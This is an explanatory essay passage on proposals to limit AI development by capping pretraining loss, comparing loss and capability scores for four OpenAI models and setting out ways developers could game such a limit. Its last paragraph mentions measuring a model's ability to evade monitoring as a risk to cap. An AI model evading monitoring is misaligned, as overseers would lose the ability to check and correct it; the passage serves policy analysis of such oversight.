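In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that developers use a different measure, pretraining loss, to set shared limits, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute because it reflects better pretraining algorithms as well as extra compute.

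Loss still leaves out what happens after pretraining. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how large that gap can be. The capability index combines results from many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 score higher. GPT-4.5 scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would treat those two models as nearly equal.

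A developer could also manipulate the loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but a change in the tokenizer or the training objective might be harder to judge. Developers could also keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because it would give people more time and others could add further limits later.

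Kaplan prefers to combine several measures. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), these would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer than compute to the risks that regulators care about. However, developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training starts.
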